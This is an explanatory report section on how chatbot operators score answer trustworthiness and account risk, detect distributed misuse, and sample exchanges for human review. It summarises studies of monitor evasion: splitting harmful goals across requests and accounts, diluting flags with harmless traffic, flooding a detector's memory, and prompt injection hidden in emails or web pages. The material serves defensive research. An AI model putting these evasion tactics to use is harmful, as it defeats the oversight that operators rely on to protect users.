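Cleanlab's commercial product, the Trustworthy Language Model, works with any language model and also uses probabilities, according to *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), which appears to come from Cleanlab itself. Customers can choose the number of repeated answers and how the software measures similarity, and can switch self-assessment on or off. According to Cleanlab's *Advanced Usage*, the product can also give reasons for a low score, such as that the question was unclear or that the model almost gave a contradictory answer.

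These checks cost money because five repeated answers and one self-assessment add six model calls for each answer scored. Scoring all the traffic in the running example would take 6,000,000 extra calls a day, so a deployer might score only answers where a mistake would be serious.

### What tests of answer scores have found

Recent comparisons don't show a clear winner. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested BSDetector alongside semantic entropy and other methods on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. BSDetector didn't score best on any of the seven figures reported. Agreement between answers may be hard to measure for programs, because two correct ones can look completely different. The test covered the method published in 2023, not Cleanlab's current product.

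*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' stated confidence helped to predict their errors but was too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that changing the prompt doesn't consistently correct this overconfidence, although combining stated confidence with repeated answers can help. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), having models check their own answers sometimes worked better than a score based on the average probability of the words in the answer, but did not always beat one based on their total probability. A deployer therefore has to test a score on its own questions, with the model it uses.

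### Choosing how many answers to accept

An answer trust score becomes useful when a deployer accepts high-scoring answers and sends the rest elsewhere. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the deployer ranks all the answers by trust score.

| Answers accepted, highest scores first | Wrong answers among them | Error rate | Answers left to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
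| 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 |
| 800 | 32 | 4% | 200 |
| 950 | 76 | 8% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage, which here means the share of answers accepted, not the share of traffic recorded. If the score is good, the error rate falls steeply as the deployer accepts fewer answers, whereas a useless score would leave it at about 10% in every row.

The curve matters most at low error rates, since a hospital might accept 1% but not 4%. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that entropy scores from some models were unreliable for deciding which answers to withhold. Entropy can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0. The researchers combined entropy with a probe that predicts from the model's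 activations whether an answer is correct. Across three sets of general and medical questions and four model families, the combined score generally produced better curves and calibration than entropy alone. As with other probes, a deployer can use this one only if it runs the model itself.

People can check very few of the answers that a large service withholds. A service that produced 1,000,000 answers a day and accepted 80% would withhold 200,000, which is 1,000 times the review budget in the running example. It would therefore have to handle most low-scoring answers automatically, for example by having a stronger model try again or by telling the user that the chatbot isn't sure.

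### Why a correct answer can still be dangerous

Suppose someone asks how to break into a company's server, and the model describes a method that works. If the model gives the same method ten times and rates it as correct, the answer will have a high trust score. The score would be the same whether the user was a thief or a tester hired by the company.

OpenAI's rules on cybersecurity work distinguish between whether the user can be trusted and whether the answer is correct. They prohibit work that could serve attack or defence if the user has malicious intent or lacks permission, neither of which affects the answer's correctness.

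Flagging answers with low trust scores would be a counterproductive way to find misuse. A model's failed attempt at writing malware would probably score low and go to a reviewer, while working malware would score high and pass without review. To judge the danger, an operator needs a risk score for the exchange and, when a request could be either innocent or criminal, information about the account.

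### Updating an account's score

Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an abuser, and a classifier flags 30% of an abuser's exchanges and 1% of everyone else's. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an account belongs to an abuser after each new exchange:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this result for an abuser / chance of this result for anyone else)

The starting odds are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies them by 0.30/0.01 = 30, and an exchange without a flag multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. Three flags in three exchanges therefore give odds of 27,000 to 9,999.

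| Account's history | Probability that it belongs to an abuser |
| --- | --- |
| No exchanges yet | 0.01% |
| 1 flag in 1 exchange | 0.3% |
| 2 flags in 2 exchanges | 8.3% |
| 3 flags in 3 exchanges | 73% |
| 3 flags in 20 exchanges | 0.7% |

The last two rows have the same number of flags but very different probabilities, because the 17 exchanges without a flag are evidence of honesty and lower the odds by a factor of more than 360. An operator that suspends every account after three flags would treat both accounts the same. An account trust score could be 100% minus the probability in the table, though real systems use more information. Microsoft's pattern score, for example, also reflects severity and signs of intent.

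Under this calculation, about ten unflagged exchanges cancel one flag, so an abuser could send harmful requests in the morning and restore their score with recipe questions in the afternoon. To prevent this, an operator can limit how much harmless traffic improves a score, or score each conversation separately and use the worst result.

### When flags are not independent

The calculation assumes that, for a given type of user, a flag on one exchange doesn't make a flag on the next more likely. A crime novelist who writes about violence every day breaks this assumption. If the classifier flags 6 of the novelist's first 20 exchanges, the formula gives a 99.8% probability of abuse.

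The error comes from using the average flag rate of 1% for every harmless user. Suppose instead that 1 in 100 harmless accounts belongs to someone like the novelist, with a flag rate of 30%, and that the other harmless accounts have a rate of about 0.7%. The average is still 1%, but 1,000,000 accounts would include 100 abusers and about 10,000 novelists. Three flags in three exchanges are equally likely in both groups, so the probability that such an account belongs to an abuser is about 1%, not 73%. More flags can't raise it further, because they don't distinguish abusers from novelists.

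Repeated text causes a similar error. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined chat logs for jailbreaks, insults and other mistreatment of chatbots. Of the flagged messages, 37.4% exactly repeated an earlier flagged message, though not necessarily one from the same user. The 6,403 jailbreak flags came from 2,199 different texts. Pasting the same jailbreak ten times gives the operator little more evidence than pasting it once. Applications that resend the conversation with every request can make this worse, because one violent paragraph may trigger the classifier again in every later exchange.

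An operator can count each flagged text once and limit how much one conversation adds to an account's score. It can also estimate separate flag rates for different kinds of use, such as fiction and security work. These measures don't identify the rare abuser who pretends to be a novelist, so a person or an automated reviewer has to read the text before the operator acts.

An account could also have a bad record with one detector and a clean one with another. In the same logs, a word list aimed at abuse of the chatbot showed almost no agreement with a moderation model's harassment labels. Their kappa was 0.12, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

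### Letting old evidence fade

People change, accounts change hands, and classifiers improve, so operators may want old flags to count for less. A common way to do this is to halve a flag's weight after a fixed period:

weight = 0.5^(age of the flag / half-life)

If a flag's weight halves every 30 days, it is 1 for a new flag, 0.5 after 30 days and 0.125 after 90 days. The account's current total is the sum of its flags' weights.

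Suppose the classifier flags every request from the attacker who sends one suspicious request every ten days, and the operator investigates accounts with a total above 3. With a half-life of 30 days, the attacker's total passes 3 at the fifth flag, 40 days after the first. With a half-life of 7 days, the total never exceeds 1.6, so the attacker can continue indefinitely without being investigated.

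With a long half-life, false flags accumulate on heavy users' accounts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a harmless customer who sends 20 exchanges a day gets a false flag about every five days. With a half-life of 30 days, that customer's total settles at about 9, well above the attacker's. The operator therefore has to compare each account's total with the number of flags expected for its volume of traffic. The Bayesian calculation accounts for volume by also counting exchanges without flags.

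### Misuse split over many requests

An account won't accumulate flags if none of its requests looks harmful on its own. An attacker who wants a phishing kit can ask for a login page in one conversation, an email about password resets in another, and code for sending email in a third. A web developer might ask for the same things.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much it helps to read the whole sequence. In part of their benchmark, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests within one conversation, and an agent carries them out. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of these attacks, while one that read everything up to that point caught 96%. Each was allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which is far too many for human review.

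The better monitor often flagged conversations too early. Its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 17% of the harmful conversations, compared with 50% for the best monitor on this measure. Most of the badly timed flags came during preparations that did no direct harm. They are therefore poor grounds for stopping an agent, but they could be weak evidence in an account score.

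Most monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused the harmful request. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent never did the harm. But for an account score, a refused request can still be evidence of what the user wanted. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-copies of requests the system has already denied and for sudden changes in what a user is trying to do.

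An account score also has to separate the user's actions from those of an outside attacker. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The account holder may be the victim, so a flag for the agent's behaviour shouldn't count against the account. The 96% monitor, which judged the purpose of the requested tasks, did little better than chance at recognising these attacks, but a version that judged the agent's actions recognised almost all of them.

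*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) studies attacks that one user spreads over separate conversations. Its detector, also called Magnet, uses a list of attacks that experts have broken down into parts. A language model reads the answers in each conversation and marks which parts the user has obtained. The detector adds these to a permanent inventory for the user and raises a flag when the inventory contains a large enough share of any attack's parts. Asking for the same part twice or adding harmless conversations doesn't change the inventory. The detector can only find attacks that are on the experts' list.

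Magnet caught 75% of the attacks in the test, while a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6%. A third detector, which kept only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history, caught 72%. In another test, an attacker could fill that detector's memory by repeating one conversation 25 times, which cut the share of attacks it caught from 59% to 43%. The same tactic cut Magnet's share from 73% to 66%.

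The published percentages imply that Magnet wrongly flagged 6 of 168 harmless cases, or 3.6%. On a service with a million harmless users, that rate would produce about 36,000 false flags. Some of the "harmless" cases were failed attacks, so the rate for ordinary users could be lower. But a permanent inventory may become less accurate over time, because a web developer who uses a model for years will eventually ask for a login page, a password email and code for sending it.

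Other methods need no list of attacks. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a way to detect attempts to copy a model by asking it a great many questions. The method compares the overall mix of meanings in a batch of requests with that of normal past traffic. It worked on 14 pairings of attack and normal traffic, both for single users and for batches from several users. Because it relies on changes in the overall mix, it would probably miss a few dangerous requests among thousands of normal ones.

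### Repeat offenders with new accounts

A trust score tied to an account doesn't follow a user who opens a new account. Before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, for example, the attacker had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. In the Bayesian example, a banned abuser who returns under a new name starts again at the initial probability of 0.01%. An attacker can also split a task into small parts across many accounts at once.

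Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through identifiers that are harder to replace, such as payment cards, devices, login tokens and internet addresses, but have not tested this. These links can also connect innocent people, such as students who share an internet address in a university residence or family members who share a card. If the operator treats a link as proof, one person's ban can spread to others, so a link is better used as a reason to look more closely.

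*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that instead links accounts by the similarity of their requests. The monitor gives each request a risk score and groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews the most suspicious ones together to judge whether they form an attack. About 99% of requests never reach this step, so it delays few users.

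The researchers divided cyberattacks among several accounts and hid them in a stream of harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and refused requests in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. At a ratio of a hundred to one, it caught 66% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

The table compares these results with those for monitors that read less. The tests used different attacks and traffic, so only results in the same row can be compared.

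| Study | Attacks caught by reading less | Attacks caught by reading more | Harmless cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pramod and colleagues | 78%, one message | 96%, the whole conversation | up to 10% |
| Isak and Dressman | 45%, one conversation | 75%, all of a user's conversations | 1.8% and 3.6%, calculated from the published percentages |
| Brown and colleagues, 100 harmless conversations per harmful one | 55%, one conversation | 66%, similar requests from all users | 1.5% |

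The advantage of combining accounts shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the running example has about 10,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. Performance on a real service could therefore be worse than the last row suggests.

Brown and colleagues also had six people who could see how the monitor worked attack successive versions of it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. The attackers found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter an attack over several clusters, and the researchers changed the monitor in response. But the attackers often reused variants of the same jailbreak under new IDs, which made them easier to catch.

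### Verified access for cybersecurity work

A provider can also ask users to prove who they are before it gives them riskier capabilities. OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations using its API in 2025. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check verified organisations rather than individual users, and that providers also needed to profile users' behaviour.

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security professionals whose legitimate requests a model might otherwise refuse. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products.

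| Tier | Who can get it | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | no special approval needed | normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | approved individuals and organisations | fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | approved organisations | fewer refusals on more capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra, and access to models specialised in cybersecurity |

OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could help improve security more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator has to turn on access for particular users or projects. The company may not use this access in products for its own customers. This restriction matters because OpenAI has verified the company but not the people who might use its products.

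Verification changes the starting probability in the Bayesian calculation. If it reduced the share of abusers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, three flags in three exchanges would give a probability of 21% instead of 73%. OpenAI hasn't published the share of abusers among verified users, so these figures are only illustrative. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and the company continues to use other safeguards.

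A verified account is also more valuable to steal, so individual members must sign in with a physical security key whose secret can't be copied to another device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave a deadline of 1 September 2026, while OpenAI's help page gives 1 October for existing members. A stolen password is useless without the key, but the key doesn't stop a verified member from misusing the account.

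OpenAI also wants to be able to monitor these users. In April it warned that its more permissive models might come with limits for customers whose traffic it couldn't see, particularly those with zero data retention. To use GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialised models, such customers must now set up Private Safety Processing, which detects patterns without showing OpenAI the text.

*OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan to admit vetted agencies from every level of US government with Project Glasswing, the much smaller, closed consortium through which Anthropic initially released its Mythos model. A small group is easier to vet, but it leaves out many people who defend ordinary companies and local governments.

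### Errors that fall unevenly on groups of users

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups, and adding up flags by account makes those differences larger. In the Google DeepMind tests described earlier, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, about a tenfold difference. If an operator restricted every account with at least three flags in 20 exchanges, and flags were independent, the rule would restrict about 0.04% of harmless programmers and about 15% of harmless security professionals, about a 400-fold difference.

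The real gap is probably smaller, because those security questions deliberately resemble attacks. But the same effect applies to any group a classifier flags more often, such as people writing in a language that was rare in its training data. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* reports an audit in which only 1.3% of a word list's flags for hate were correct. People who discuss racism, including its targets, are likely to use many of the listed words, and an account score built on such flags would count their conversations against them.

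Verification can correct some of these errors, since an approved security professional gets fewer refusals. But it doesn't help people who can't pass the checks. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to be at least 18, pay for a suitable plan and own an approved security key. It also doesn't offer the programme in every region, so a capable volunteer in an excluded country gets the same access as someone OpenAI knows nothing about. If an applicant fails identity verification, support staff can't overrule the result or explain the checks behind it.

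Mistakes in the verification system also affect honest users. OpenAI removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access because of a technical problem and acknowledged that it was at fault. Those users had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

Governments can also require providers to treat users differently. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that a US directive in June barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply. A rule based on nationality ignores account history, so it treats a foreign hospital's security team the same as a foreign criminal.

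An operator can check whether some groups are wrongly restricted more often than others by having people review a random sample of restricted accounts from each group and comparing how many restrictions were mistakes. It also needs the number of harmless accounts in each group, because a small group can have few mistaken restrictions even if its error rate is high. Collecting users' language, country or profession for this purpose creates another sensitive record. Some comparisons need less personal data, such as those between languages that the software can recognise from the text.

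## Choosing which exchanges people read

Reviewers read exchanges to find harmful ones that someone should act on, and to estimate how many harmful ones there are in total. They should start their search with the exchanges that have the highest risk scores, but the estimate requires a sample in which every exchange, even one with a very low score, has a known chance of selection.

A sample that is good for finding harmful exchanges is poor for describing the traffic as a whole, and vice versa. Suppose an operator handles a million exchanges a day, and the 200 with the highest scores include 60 harmful ones. The operator can act on those 60 but learns nothing from the sample about the other 999,800 exchanges. A random sample of 200 would represent all the traffic, but on 98% of days it would contain no harmful exchanges.

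The choice of sample also changes how good a scorer looks. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) tested an automatic scorer of chatbot answers on deliberately hard cases and on representative ones. In one condition, the scorer's precision was 66.7% on the hard cases and 95.8% on the representative ones. The hard cases also reversed the ranking of three conditions from best to worst. The raters were language models, so these figures measure agreement with another model rather than with people.

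Even for finding cases, ranking by risk alone isn't always best. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking a model's answers by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, how much harm they would do and how long a review would take. In a test where reviewers could check 20% of answers, this ranking and a ranking by risk alone reduced exposure to wrong answers by almost the same amount. The broader ranking did better on another measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer could fix.

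User complaints can't replace a count of how often harmful content appears. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. The estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, and the researchers note that some people don't report content they were looking for. Such underreporting is probably worse for chatbots, because the person who sees a harmful answer often asked for it.

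### What a random sample can show

In a simple random sample, every exchange has the same chance of selection, here 200 in 1,000,000, so the harmful share of the sample is an unbiased estimate of the harmful share of the traffic. But reviewers will find a harmful exchange only about once in 50 days, as calculated earlier.

After 30 days they will have read 6,000 exchanges, and there is a 55% chance that none of them was harmful. An operator might take a clean month as good news. To see how little it proves, suppose that a share *b* of all exchanges is harmful. The chance that *n* random reviews find nothing is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *b* gives the rule of three:

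highest plausible share ≈ 3 / *n*

If reviewers read 6,000 exchanges and find none harmful, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than 0.05% of exchanges are harmful, or 500 a day. This limit is five times the true number.

Reviewers reading 200 exchanges a day would have to read 30,000 without finding a harmful one, which takes 150 days, to bring the upper limit down to 100 harmful exchanges a day. Estimating the true number to within 20% would take 13 years, because they would need to find about 96 harmful exchanges, which means reading 960,000 at random.

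Random samples work much better for common problems. If 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, reviewing 400 random answers takes two days and measures the error rate to within about 3 percentage points.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged exchanges separately

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups and takes a separate random sample from each. One obvious way to group exchanges is by whether the scorer with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags them. Suppose reviewers read 150 flagged and 50 unflagged exchanges a day.

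| Group | Exchanges a day | Harmful | Read by reviewers | Each harmful find counts as | Reviewers find a harmful one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 10,089 | 90 | 150 | about 67 | 1.3 times a day |
| Unflagged | 989,911 | 10 | 50 | about 19,800 | once in 5.4 years |

Because the two groups have different chances of selection, a simple average of the 200 reviews would be badly wrong. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by dividing each case by its chance of selection:

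estimated number of harmful exchanges = Σ *yᵢ* / *πᵢ*

where *yᵢ* is 1 if a reviewer judges exchange *i* harmful and 0 if not, and *πᵢ* is the chance that the sample would include it. A flagged exchange has a chance of 150/10,089, so each harmful one stands for about 67. An unflagged exchange has a chance of 50/989,911 and stands for about 19,800.

This estimate is right on average but can be very wrong on any given day. On nearly all days, reviewers find no harmful exchange in the unflagged group, and the estimate leaves out the 10 that the scorer missed. About once every five years they find one, and that day's estimate jumps by 19,800.

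A month of this sampling gives a fair estimate for the flagged group. Reviewers find about 40 harmful exchanges in 4,500, which implies roughly 60 to 120 a day. They find none in 1,500 unflagged exchanges, but by the rule of three, the scorer could still be missing up to about 1,980 harmful exchanges a day. The scorer's true recall is 90%, but the reviews are consistent with anything from about 4% to 100%.

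Spending the whole review budget on unflagged exchanges would lower that limit only to about 495 a day and would leave the flagged ones unread. Missed harm is therefore the hardest quantity in the pipeline to measure, but calculating recall requires it.

Published checks for missed cases are often very small. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* checked 29 items for mistreatment that the detectors had missed and found four cases (13.8%, with a range of 5.5% to 30.6%). That range may be too narrow, because it assumes a simple random sample and the researchers point out that theirs was clustered.

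### Sampling in proportion to the score

A score gives more information than a flag. An exchange just below the threshold is more likely to be harmful than one near zero, so it makes sense to sample it more often. Suppose 5 of the 10 missed exchanges are among the 10,000 just below the threshold, and reviewers spend 25 of their 50 reviews of unflagged traffic there. They would find one of those 5 about every 80 days, and each one found would count as only 400 harmful exchanges. The rest of the unflagged traffic would be sampled less heavily, so the other 25 reviews would find a harmful exchange there about once in 21 years, and each one found would count as about 39,200.

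Pinterest applies the same idea without fixed groups. It gives each item a sampling weight that depends on the number of views and on a risk score. An exchange with a chatbot normally has one viewer, so an operator could use the score alone:

weight = *s*^γ + ε

where *s* is the risk score, γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores, and ε is a small constant that gives every exchange some chance of selection. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so new content isn't left out. The estimator again divides each result by its chance of selection, so the score affects what reviewers read but never counts as evidence that an item is harmful.

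An operator can draw such a sample as traffic arrives. For each item, the software picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(*U*)/weight. It keeps the 200 items with the smallest results, so it never has to hold more than 200 items in memory.

In a year of daily use, this method raised the share of rule-breaking items in Pinterest's samples by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential. Dobi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 0.5% of items broke the rules, 50 times the base rate in the running example. With γ set to 1, the margin of error was 46% narrower than when the score was ignored. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the margin by about another 15%. With γ at 4, the margin was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, and wider than when the score was ignored.

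Steep weights backfire because some harmful items have low scores. With a high γ, the sample almost never includes them, and when it does, one item dominates the estimate. A common warning sign is the effective sample size:

(Σ *a*)² / Σ *a*²

where *a* is the number of exchanges that each reviewed one stands for. For the sample of 150 flagged and 50 unflagged exchanges, it is 51. For questions unrelated to the flags, such as what share of users write in Spanish, those 200 reviews are about as useful as 51 random ones.

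A poor risk score makes this kind of estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In the researchers' simulation, making the score much less accurate increased the margin of error by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. An operator can therefore replace its scorer and still compare new estimates with earlier ones, as long as it records each exchange's chance of selection. It can also use the same sample to compare languages or products, although the estimates for small groups will be less certain.

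Operators can also use earlier reviews to choose each new case. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that favours the cases a model is least sure about, updates the model after each human label and still produces an unbiased estimate. It was usually more efficient than an older method that goes through cases in a fixed order, but simpler methods, including random sampling, sometimes did better. The basic formula can understate the uncertainty when there are few labels, so the paper recommends a corrected version. Operators looking for rare harm need particular care, because they have few harmful examples from which to judge the uncertainty.

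### Correcting a judge's count

A language model can label far more exchanges than people can. Pinterest uses one to label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of three typical policy areas, and people check a random subsample. When a model does most of the labeling, the operator uses the reviewers' labels mainly to measure the model's mistakes and correct the totals.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. With the symbols used earlier for risk scores, it is

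*b* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

where *p* is the share of cases the judge flags, *f* its false-positive rate, *r* its recall and *b* the true share. Suppose a judge marks 14% of a chatbot's answers as wrong. People's labels show that it catches 80% of wrong answers and also marks 5% of correct ones as wrong. The corrected share is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 12%.

The estimates of *f* and *r* come from a limited number of human labels, so the margin of error has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. In simulations with 200 human labels and 1,000 judged cases, the researchers' 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's uncorrected verdicts almost never did.

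The correction is much less reliable when harm is rare. In the running example, a judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 1,090 exchanges a day, and the formula would correctly reduce this to 100. But if the judge's real false-positive rate were 0.11% and the operator still used 0.1%, the corrected number would be 211. If the real rate were 0.09%, the result would be an impossible −11 or so. Measuring the rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 human labels on harmless exchanges, which is more than five years of the review budget.

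As with flags, false positives matter more than missed cases when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues therefore apply the correction once the judge's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. They also treat a sudden rise as suspect until the judge has relabelled the same items and experts have checked those that affect the estimate most.

Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide human labels between harmful and harmless cases. For the scorer with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, their formula gives about 31 harmless cases for each harmful one, because small errors in the false-positive rate cause most of the error in the estimate.

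Using a judge can give a less precise estimate than counting the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots, and none gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. One judge did on an easier benchmark. Their formula implies that in the running example, a judge with 90% recall would need a false-positive rate below about 0.007%, or roughly 70 false flags a day, to improve on human labels alone.

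The judge's error rates can also change with the model whose answers it marks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by *r* − *f*, the denominator of the formula. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with the same error rates, one comparison favoured the worse model with high confidence. An operator that changes its chatbot's model should therefore collect new human labels before comparing the new model's error rate with the old one's.

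### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct a model's average directly, without estimating recall and the false-positive rate separately. The estimate is

model's average on all cases − average of (model's label − human label) on the cases people read

The researchers call the second average the rectifier. Suppose a judge marks 14% of 100,000 answers as wrong. People read 400 other answers, chosen at random, and find 13% wrong, while the judge marked 15% of the same 400 as wrong. The judge's figure was 2 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 answers is 12%.

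Using the judge reduces the margin of error. Suppose that, of the 400 answers in this example, the judge marked 16 correct ones as wrong and missed 8 wrong ones. The margin is then ±2.4 percentage points, compared with ±3.3 from the human labels alone. Without the judge, reviewers would have to read about 750 answers to get the same precision.

The method requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy, but an inaccurate judge widens the margin. The width depends mostly on how often the judge and the reviewers disagree. In the running example, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate disagrees with reviewers about 100 times as often as a harmful exchange occurs, so the basic method would give a margin about ten times as wide as human labels alone would. A later version called PPI++ avoids most of this widening by giving the judge less weight when its labels don't help.

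The human labels also have to come from the same kind of traffic as the cases being measured. Lee and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference became biased when the labelled set had a different share of correct answers from the test set, while the Rogan–Gladen formula did not. But the formula assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and Fiedler's biology results show that they may not, so old labels are risky with either method. The safest choice is to draw a new sample from current traffic, either at random or weighted with known chances of selection.

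### Detecting a decline with few human labels

An operator also needs to know when things get worse. If it runs a standard 95% test every day, it will eventually get a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines prediction-powered inference with bounds that remain valid however often the operator checks.

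Their monitor first estimates the model's normal error rate and adds a margin for uncertainty. At each later step it receives one case with a human label and 15 labelled only by another model. It uses these to update a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on the average error rate > upper bound on the normal error rate + tolerated increase

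The researchers tested this on a small language model that answered questions from several public benchmarks. From step 200 they added questions that the model couldn't answer correctly. The true average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, while a version that used only the human labels raised it at about step 530.

Better labelling models led to earlier alarms, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest of the five tested, and at step 509 with the weakest. In a separate test on images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and the version with only human labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without any human labels did not detect the decline during the test.

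In repeated runs without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate on the language task stayed below its target of 15%. The researchers' usual setting allows up to a 25% chance that a healthy system will trigger an alarm at some point. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer for real ones.

A delay of 220 steps may be acceptable for checking a chatbot's accuracy, since it would last just over a day with one human label per step and 200 reviews a day. But the monitor averages over the whole period since it started, so a long good record can delay detection of a new problem. Suppose the error rate rises by 20 percentage points and the operator tolerates a rise of 5. The true average passes the limit within 34 steps if the change comes after 100 good steps, but takes 334 if it comes after 1,000. Detecting the change takes additional time. An operator can restart the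 average regularly, but each restart creates another chance of a false alarm.

The tests involved a large fall in accuracy, not rare misuse. If harmful exchanges doubled from 100 to 200 a day, their share of traffic would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to detect with a few hundred labels.

### A two-tier proposal for hospitals

In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose that in health care, automated metrics and judge models should screen outputs often and cheaply, while people review the flagged cases at longer intervals. The researchers call their approach capability-based monitoring because it groups tasks that depend on the same ability, such as summarising or translating, instead of monitoring each task separately.

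In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write consultation notes and draft discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines samples from all three tasks, it discovers that the omissions occur when the input is too long, and it can fix all three tasks at once. Combining helps statistically because three samples of equal size together have a margin of error about 42% smaller than one alone. But it could also hide a fault that affects only one task.

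This is a proposal without test results, and it doesn't specify how often to run each check or what should trigger an alarm. Kellogg and colleagues call for people to check the judge periodically. That check would need to include a random sample of outputs the judge had passed, because people who read only flagged outputs can't learn what the judge misses.

### How often to review

At Pinterest, studies that relied on human labels took place monthly or quarterly because labelling took days to weeks. A language model now does most of the labelling, so the company gets results within 24 hours and measures every day. It compares seven-day averages and alerts an employee when the change is larger than chance would normally explain. In three typical policy areas, the smallest change it could reliably detect was between 5% and 6.5% of the usual level.

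An operator with only 200 human reviews a day can't react quickly to rare harm. A week of random sampling covers 1,400 exchanges and would include 0.14 harmful ones on average. Even if abuse rose tenfold, to 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, the week's sample would have a 25% chance of containing none. The stratified sample works better for harm that the scorer recognises. It would include about 9 harmful exchanges in a normal week and about 19 if abuse doubled, which is usually a large enough rise to notice. If the scorer doesn't recognise the new abuse, neither sample is likely to reveal it.

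The days that reviewed exchanges come from matter as well as the number of exchanges. If reviewers take all of a week's cases from one day's traffic, there is a 57% chance that a three-day campaign doesn't include that day. If they take a month's cases from one day, the chance is 90%. Sampling every day avoids these gaps without requiring more reviews, even if the operator calculates the results only once a month.

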